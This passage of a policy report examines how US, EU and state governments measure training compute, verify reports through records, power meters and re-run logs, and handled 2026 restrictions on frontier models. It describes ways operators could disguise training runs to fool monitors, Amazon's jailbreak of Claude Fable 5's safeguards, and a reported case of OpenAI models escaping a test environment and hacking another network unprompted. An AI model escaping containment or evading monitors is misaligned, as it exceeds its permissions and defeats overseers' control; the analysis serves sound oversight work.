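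BIS already had a better unit, total processing performance (TPP), which its export rules use to rate chips. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The example chip scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 in 16-bit work and 2,000 × 8 = 16,000 in 8-bit work, so the format doesn't affect its score. But BIS had taken its thresholds for AI models and clusters from the executive order, which counted operations without adjusting for the number of bits.

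Number format also affects estimates of the compute used in a finished training run. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 29 days in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of their 8-bit peak, for a total of 2 × 10^26 operations. If the developer calculates the total using 40% of the 16-bit peak instead, it reports half that number, which is just at the threshold.

### What counts as training

The other way to estimate training compute starts from the model. The basic step in AI arithmetic multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and BIS specified that this counts as two operations. For each token of training text, a model uses each of its parameters in one such step to make a prediction, and in about two more to learn from the error. That gives the usual approximation

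C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. (In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N covers only those.) A model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the US threshold. A developer that counted each multiply-and-add as one operation would report half as many, so a one-line note in the BIS text removed a twofold ambiguity.

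A second ambiguity was whether the BIS threshold counted repeated calculations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that chips often repeat calculations during training because this takes less memory than storing the results. If they repeat the whole prediction step, the 6 in the formula becomes 8, and training the same model takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations. On a literal reading, the threshold included the repeated operations, but a developer that relied on the formula would leave them out and conclude that it had nothing to report.

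The scope of "training" can matter even more. The figures below are invented, but they show how the total for this model could grow.

| Work | Operations (× 10^25) | Running total (× 10^25) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on a large body of text | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| Training text written by an older model | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| A failed run that the developer abandoned | 3.0 | 15.5 |

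BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and explicitly included fine-tuning. But the duty to report applied to a training *run* above 10^26 operations. A company could argue that pre-training and reinforcement learning were two runs, neither large enough to report. Generating the synthetic text probably fell outside the definition, because the older model was not learning when it did so. The failed run would be a separate run below the threshold.

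Whether to count failed runs depends on what the number is for. A regulator that uses compute as a rough guide to danger should leave them out, because they add nothing to the finished model's abilities. They should be included if the regulator wants to know how much its developers can do.

The European Union has settled more of these questions. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the US figure. According to the Act's preamble, the total includes work meant to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, so developers can't avoid the threshold by splitting that work into separate runs. If every figure in the table were ten times smaller, pre-training alone would fall below the EU threshold, but the first three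 rows together would exceed it.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let developers estimate the total either from the hardware or from the size of the model and its training data. They accept an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, so a model with a reported 9 × 10^24 operations might have used almost 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. BIS had no such rule, but its text counted integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer could not reduce its total by switching to integer arithmetic.

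Thresholds also need updating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes a recommendation to raise the EU figure to 10^26 and review it periodically. The Act allows changes but gives no formula for them. Thresholds differ far more among proposals for international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of these proposals. Four name thresholds, and the level at which they would prohibit training ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

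Writing good counting rules requires people who have run large training jobs and know which parts of a job use the operations, as well as measurement specialists who can judge how much error is acceptable. BIS's engineers know how to rate a chip's performance, but that is only the first part of the calculation. NIST would be better suited to write the rest of the rules, although its AI center, CAISI, would have to hire people to do it.

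### Checking a report with records

A precise reporting rule is of little use if no one can check what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the regimes it examined had an independent technical way to verify reported training compute or to find undisclosed training runs.

Chip sales records put an upper limit on how much computation a company could have done. A company with 5,000 H100-class chips at 40% of their peak would need about 19 months to reach 10^26 operations, so a regulator could safely doubt that it had trained such a model last spring. But American developers don't need an export licence to buy chips at home, so BIS's licence records don't cover those purchases. A licence also doesn't show that the chips were delivered. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes records that the House Foreign Affairs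 Committee's chairman released that month. They showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers as of May, but that none had shipped by then.

Sales records also miss rented chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies barred from buying the best chips appeared free to rent time on them in other countries, and that data centres grew in Southeast Asia to serve them. Cloud providers' records would fill this gap, since they show who rented how many chips and for how long. But they do not show what the customer ran, and a developer that split its work among several providers might look like a small customer to each one.

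### Checking a report with power meters

An inspector can learn something about what chips are doing from physical measurements. During training, chips calculate for a moment at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in the power supply of a whole data centre. Slow chips and heat make the rhythm drift, so a test for one fixed frequency loses it. The researchers instead used a tracking method from sonar that follows the frequency as it changes.

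In simulations where the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large training run. At that rate, a data centre with no large training run would set off about three false alarms a day, so Kimpson and colleagues also tested a whole day's observation with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Of the eight ways of hiding that they tried, only extreme variation in the work per iteration defeated the tracker. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, this disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93–267%. With the same increase, a run of 10^26 operations would need about 1.9–3.7 × 10^26.

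These results are promising, but the power data came from a model rather than a real data centre. The meter works by detecting a repeating schedule, so it would also detect other work with a similar rhythm. And it can show that a training run took place but not whether the run used 8 × 10^25 operations or 2 × 10^26, which is the information needed to apply a reporting threshold.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) uses measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to derive an upper limit on how much hidden computation could have taken place, given a record of power use. The limit is tighter if the operator declares its number format, because an inspector who does not know the format has to assume the one that allows the most operations per unit of energy. Any reporting standard should therefore include a declaration of number formats.

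Sensors closer to the chip can reveal more about its workload. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cable and took ten million readings a second. They distinguished between training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models that were not in their classifier's training data. They also tried four ways of disguising training. Kimpson and colleagues describe the method as robust against many disguises but not all. A regulator would have trouble fitting such probes to 100,000 chips.

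Using the chips' built-in performance counters would be cheaper. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tested this approach on 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised. Kimpson and colleagues report 98.2% accuracy, falling to 43–87% on the hardest disguised cases. But the operator controls the chips and, Gargiulo and Kulp warn, could fake the readings or replay old ones.

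*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a monitor that checks whether a chip's electrical current matches the work its operator declared. The monitor worked when the inspector had a reference recording of every declared workload. When one was missing, it either raised almost constant alarms or failed to detect real violations, depending on how the inspector had set it up. Operators often change their software, so the agency would have to keep its library of recordings up to date.

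### Re-running the work and accounting for the chips

Logs allow a more direct check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how an inspector can pick random parts of a declared training run, run them again and compare the results. If 5% of the logged segments are false and the inspector re-runs 60 of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

The operator could still try to invent a log that reproduces correctly without having done the work, so the inspector also needs limits on what a valid log may contain. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combined occasional re-runs with quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour during training. They could also check whether particular data was used in the run. They tested this on models of up to two billion parameters, hundreds of times smaller than the trillion-parameter example above.

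Re-running a declared job cannot reveal an undeclared job on other chips. To detect one, an inspector has to account for the chips' time and see how much is left. Over 90 days, the cluster of 100,000 chips can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations at 40% of its peak. Its owner would have to explain about 68% of the chip time before the remainder was too small for a secret run of 10^26 operations. If the secret run could use 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed, the figure rises to 84%. With the EU threshold and 16-bit arithmetic it is 97%, so a lower threshold is much harder to verify. An operator could also claim to be using capacity for the repeated calculations that save memory while using some of it for something else.

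*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that would attach to each result a receipt recording the computation behind it. An auditor could add up the receipts from the finished model back to its random starting point. This would give a very good record of the computation that went into a model, but it would miss abandoned runs, since they leave nothing in the final weights. A regulator would also have to wait until developers had replaced their existing chips.

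On-site inspectors could count chips, read logs and question staff. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would also require their written approval for large runs, after they had seen the code, the data and an estimate of the operations. US policy has been more cautious. In March 2026, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft export rule that would have made many foreign buyers of AI chips accept inspections by US authorities (Tom's Hardware, *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*).

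A first American reporting rule would probably need only purchase and cloud records, logs that developers must keep, and re-runs of samples of the work. Power meters could be added later, once somebody has tried them in a real data centre. BIS has the investigators to obtain the records but would need help to judge the logs.

### How well BIS fits the job

BIS has experience with the chip trade and already uses outside laboratories to check technical claims. Under a January 2026 rule, exporters of certain chips to China must first have a third party in the United States test the chips' performance (Mondaq, *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem*, 2026). BIS could have required the same kind of check for reported compute. It has less experience with model testing, and its staff would have had to interpret the developers' red-team reports.

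The export-control agency's legal powers are much stronger than CAISI's. Under the Defense Production Act, it could have demanded documents and sworn answers from a developer and inspected its premises. But the act's maximum fine for wilfully refusing is only $10,000, which is tiny compared with a launch worth $100 million. The act also allows up to a year in prison, so deterrence would have depended on executives' fear of prosecution.

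Accountability is BIS's weakest point. The Commerce Department's commercial mission matters more for BIS than for CAISI because BIS's decisions are worth billions to chipmakers. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The following month, BIS changed its licensing policy from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

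The inquiry into Megaspeed raised a more direct question about Nvidia's influence. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped to supply restricted chips to China. According to a *New York Times* account summarised by Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents investigated the company for months on suspicion of smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. A criminal case would have had to go to Justice eventually, so the timing does not prove that Nvidia's lawyers caused the transfer. The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it, until 23 November 2026, when the company had been in the news for more than three weeks as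 part of a scandal about Huang.

Outsiders would have found it even harder to judge how BIS handled compute reports, because the Defense Production Act keeps such information confidential unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. If BIS had let a favoured developer leave reinforcement learning out of its reported compute, people outside the government probably would not have found out.

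### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The rule on rented chips shows both what BIS can do and how little independence it has. When BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November, it described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this unusual wording as a sign of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule at all. The wording also leaves unclear who should be held responsible if the rule fails.

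The rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100 chips, which fits the 16,000 TPP per chip calculated above. At 40% of their peak, 750 chips would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The limit is less than a hundredth of the level at which BIS would have asked American companies to report a cluster.

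Two features would be useful in a domestic reporting rule. First, capacity counts together across data centres that work as one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that this applies to separate sites with physical or digital links, so a company cannot escape the rule by dividing its chips between buildings. Second, exporters must obtain evidence of the data centre's checks on its customers. According to Holland & Knight, if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough evidence, the law will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes this more mildly as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before proceeding. On either reading, the company no longer benefits from missing information. A domestic rule could likewise treat unexplained chip time as a reportable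 training run.

The rule also lets exporters ship chips without the new licence to US-owned recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand if they report the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that run only systems that recommend products or content to Chinese companies' users can also avoid the licence by filing a report online. These reports could help BIS map computing power abroad.

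However, the legal basis may not hold up in court. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. A court may ask why BIS no longer needs that bill. Congress could avoid the same problem with compute reporting by writing the reporting duty into a statute, which would also survive a change of president better than Executive Order 14110 did.

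### A single office for models, chips and cloud services

Five senators had proposed such a statute in the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced it on 19 December 2024 with one other Republican, two Democrats and an independent. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office would have set standards for red-teaming, designed an evaluation for developers to run before release, and written rules for how chip sellers and cloud providers check their foreign customers. BIS and NIST would have advised it and lent it staff. One office would have seen both the test results and the chip data, making it easier to notice a developer whose reported model looked too small for its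 cluster.

The office would also have had more of the skills that BIS lacked. The bill required expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, authorised $50 million, and let the office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil-service pay scales. The $50 million is five times what Congress gave CAISI for 2026, although the office would have had far more to do.

The bill would have required developers to send their evaluation results to the office, which could have taken 90 days to review a model and could have prohibited its release if the biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber risks were too high. Knowingly releasing a prohibited model would have carried up to ten years in prison, and other breaches would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day. A developer that skipped the evaluation for a year could have been fined up to $365 million, but if the chance of detection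 were one in fifty, the expected fine would have been only $7.3 million. Even this bill would have relied more on inspection than on fines to deter hidden breaches, but it gave the office no explicit power to enter a developer's premises.

The Senate would have had to confirm the head of the office, who would have reported the outcomes of the office's reviews to Congress every year. Those outcomes are more informative than a count of inspections. But a developer could have appealed a prohibition to the Secretary of Commerce, who could have reversed it, so companies would still have had a reason to lobby the department.

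The bill was weaker on compute. It applied to models trained with a "total quantity" of more than 10^26 operations, which suggests a cumulative count, but it did not specify whether synthetic data, repeated calculations or failed runs belonged in the total. Owners of large data centres had to report only their names and the centres' locations. Developers had to evaluate a model and notify the office only when they wanted to provide it to somebody outside the company. A developer could therefore have trained a model above the threshold and used it internally for months without having to send the office its evaluation results.

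## Security agencies as testers: the 2026 model restrictions and the White House framework

In June 2026 the Commerce Department began to apply its export-control powers to AI models themselves. Within a month, US officials had made one developer withdraw its two best models and persuaded another to postpone a launch. They did not publish any test that the models had failed. The White House had told security agencies to devise such a test, and it has kept the result secret.

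### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Only selected organisations could use it. On 9 June the company released two successors built on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was released to the general public with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive work. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release.

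Amazon researchers then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about this, and that the government acted about a day later. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

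On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs a licence. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that such a letter does not need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). The letter relied on a power over emerging technologies from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An expert told the Miami Herald that Commerce had never used that power before.

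That power may not cover access to a model. The Harvard Law Review calls it unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and gets a reply, since the software stays on the company's servers. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's authority. The controls ended a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

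There is no sign that anyone applied a written technical standard. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done this analysis itself, he pointed to CAISI, the testing centre. Four House members from both parties had already asked Lutnick for the criteria and evidence threshold his department had used, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office.

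A standard might have changed the outcome. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company tested whether other models could reproduce Amazon's findings. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even the small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker no new capability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, although it says it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon.

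Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first of these. An official using the scale would have had to show some gain over existing tools before withdrawing a model. But each release improves the existing tools, so a series of models could become dangerous without any one of them adding much.

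Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after this change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. If so, the government's own testers considered the safeguards strong even though a weakness in them had prompted the shutdown.

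### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

By then OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 and had been showing it to officials for about a month. Two White House offices, one headed by the National Cyber Director and the other responsible for science policy, asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, a phrase that no official had publicly defined. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

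The offices had no licensing power over OpenAI but made a request, which the company accepted two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, whereas OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government about their participation. If officials did approve the list, they had a veto over OpenAI's preview customers.

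The only published threshold was OpenAI's, and the government had no reason to treat a developer's threshold as binding. OpenAI's safety framework has a "Critical" level for cyberattack skills, and the company judged that Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, fell below it. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself.

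CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light", and OpenAI released the model on 9 July. In Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official objected to the term, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". But Smillie (2026) reported in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" during talks with officials including Lutnick and Bessent. Altman didn't describe the changes, so outsiders can't judge whether the thirteen days of restricted access made the model safer.

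### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the military's signals-intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyberattack skills and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models exceed the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director and others. NIST's director has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

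The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the government may have had access to a model for much longer than that by the time the public gets it.

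An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the cut to 30 because developers could fit the shorter review around their other preparations, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Thirty days is probably enough for a competent team to measure capabilities, since CAISI finished testing the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in about three weeks, but it leaves little time to fix what the testers find.

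The order provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also points out that the review will have gaps if big developers decline to join or officials define the covered models too narrowly.

Under another clause, nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The White House official who denied giving OpenAI permission cited the clause as a ban on licensing. But it applies only to that section, so the Commerce Department could still use an export-control statute, as it soon did against Anthropic. Kessler linked the order to those powers in July, when he told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the order.

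For this reason, Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. Conner argues that no single step creates a licence, but that a developer that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product will treat the next request as an order. Kessler's remark and OpenAI's conduct support this reading. However, OpenAI said it accepted the limited preview as the quickest way to a broad release, and a company that wants good relations with its government might have accepted it without any threat.

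### A framework that only participants can read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline. The next day, officials went through it with selected companies and made clear that they would not publish it. Outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended these meetings or heard about them.

According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with "state of the art" capabilities and "national security risks", but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with limited staff access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. This makes the results more relevant to the public product but leaves less time to change it.

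The framework excludes open models. That is hard to justify on security grounds, because a developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did, but cannot recall published weights. CAISI can still test open models, but only after release.

Little has come out since about how the agencies use the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. In mid-October, after the White House and AI companies had reached a separate accord, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban would be damaging, since the British institute has recently found more of the published flaws in American models than CAISI has.

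Secrecy also affects companies that have not been told the rules. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that much of the industry did not know what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. A smaller developer therefore cannot tell whether its next model will need a review, or prepare for a test it knows about only from the press.

### Which agency should lead

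At least five offices took part in the two June cases. Lutnick signed the letters, the National Cyber Director and the science office approached OpenAI, CAISI ran tests, and Bessent joined the negotiations. The executive order had already given the main technical decision to the NSA, which had no visible role in either case. Gold reports in *'It feels like early COVID'* that officials defended this spread of duties to CNN as suitable for a technology that affects so many industries. But a developer may have to satisfy every office that claims authority, and it has no obvious place to appeal a result it disputes.

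Gold found that much of the industry wants CAISI to lead because of its expertise and its existing agreements with developers. Some officials would prefer to run testing through the NSA, which already works with CAISI. Opponents say that only CAISI has suitable staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. The White House told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of meetings between agencies, which has made it hard for CAISI to argue its own case.

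The National Cyber Director's office has influence because it is part of the White House, but it coordinates policy and is not a testing laboratory. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that in the spring the office discussed having the Pentagon lead safety tests of models for federal, state and local government. The Treasury's claim is less technical. The order puts it in charge of a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies coordinate how they find software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes. That work uses AI models but does not require the Treasury to judge them.

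### Two bills that would make testing compulsory

Congress could settle the question by statute. Two bills would assign the testing to an existing agency with secure facilities and require developers to take part.

| | Executive Order 14409 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | NSA, Treasury and CISA, in secret | Department of Energy | Commerce Department |
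| Who tests | Several agencies | Department of Energy | NSA |
| Must developers take part? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main risks | Cyberattacks | Misuse and loss of control | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological weapons |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have to join an Energy Department testing programme and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. They could not deploy a model without taking part, but the bill sets no pass mark. The department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it already has scientists with security clearances. It would use what it learned from the programme to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress.

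The fine for deploying a model without taking part would be at least $1 million a day. Unlike a skipped internal test, this breach would almost certainly be detected. But a developer that gained $100 million by launching a month early would pay only about $30 million at the minimum rate. The department would have to charge more than $3.3 million a day to make the early launch unprofitable.

The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced in the House on 10 November 2026, separates rule-writing from testing more clearly. Under the bill, as MeriTalk describes it, the Commerce Department would write the rules with the Defense Department, the NSA and others. Before releasing a covered model, or deploying one after a substantial change, a developer would give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment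 plans. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate the model and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

The deadline protects developers from officials who might block a product by never finishing a review. It also makes the safeguard depend on the agency's staffing. If five developers each release a covered model every two months, about the average pace of the leading laboratories, the NSA will have 30 reviews a year. It will have two or three under way at any time if each takes 30 days, and about five if each takes 60, before counting substantial changes to older models. An administration that disliked the law could understaff the testing team and let every model through by default. Much would also depend on whether the deadline clock stopped while a developer's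 information was incomplete.

### What security agencies know, and what they hide

The best argument for security agencies is that some tests require classified information. To find out whether a model could help build a weapon, a tester must know which steps are difficult and what a correct answer looks like, and governments classify much of that. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave Gold the example of testing whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the clearances to replace government reviews. The NSA also sees how foreign hackers work, so its cyber tests could resemble real attacks more closely than a public benchmark does.

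A classified laboratory is also useful for storing an unreleased model, but the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering details of many models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

The government can test models without keeping its criteria secret. It could classify the test problems but disclose which kinds of ability it measures, how a result leads to a restriction, and how a developer can challenge it. The June order classifies the whole benchmarking process, which protects the test problems but also hides any arbitrary decisions.

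Five senators made a related objection in a letter of 3 August, published by Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026). They accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns, but called its approach ad hoc and unpredictable. They argued that customers who fear suddenly losing access to a model will hesitate to build on it, and that some will choose Chinese models. The evidence for this is still thin. The senators noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the Anthropic directive, but share prices move for many reasons. More practically, they demanded written criteria that distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, and a process of notice, rebuttal and appeal.

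Unpublished criteria are especially risky when the tester's department is in a dispute with one of the companies. The NSA belongs to the Department of War, which had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A federal court ruled against that designation in August, while a related case continued. Rasser argues that outsiders could reasonably suspect the June directive was retaliation, though he does not claim it was, and that even a sound technical case needs a fair procedure. He proposes creating a security review agency by statute, with its own emergency powers and safeguards against capture. The usual worry is that industry would capture such an agency. Rasser replies that a private company's unvalidated claims had already shaped a government decision in June.

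The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a smaller change. It objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch an error. Under its proposal, federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would assess models as a third party, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, while cleared agencies would keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for funding. But the centres it names already work for the Defense Department or other security agencies, so they would be more independent of developers than of the NSA.

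A security agency is also likely to focus on threats it already knows. The June order's benchmark measures only cyberattack skills. The American AI Security Act also covers weapons, but according to MeriTalk it does not require the NSA to check whether a model might escape its developer's control. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment during an internal evaluation and hacked into another organisation's network without being instructed to. A government review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent that.

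## State laws that use existing agencies: California, New York and Illinois

The federal review of 2026 takes place shortly before a model's release. Laws in California, New York and Illinois apply earlier, because they also cover models that a developer uses only inside the company. California and Illinois gave the work to their emergency-management agencies, and New York set up an office inside its financial regulator, so none of the three states created a separate AI regulator.

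The laws share most of their definitions. They apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They target catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. A large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and reduces such risks, and must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model.

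### Who does what

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and, every three months, summaries of what developers have found about the risks of using their models internally. The office can make rules only to accept a federal reporting requirement as equivalent to the state's. The Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them. Only the attorney general can sue under the law.

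New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It places an office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers in the state (New York State Senate, 2026). The office, now called DIGIT, can write rules, including new reporting duties, and can fine developers that fail to register. Penalties for other breaches require a lawsuit by the attorney general.

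Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that some duties begin a year later. The division of labour described below comes partly from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed version of the bill, which predates the signed act.

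| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports? | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who makes rules? | Emergency services office, on federal equivalents only | DIGIT | Emergency management agency, on federal equivalents and registration forms |
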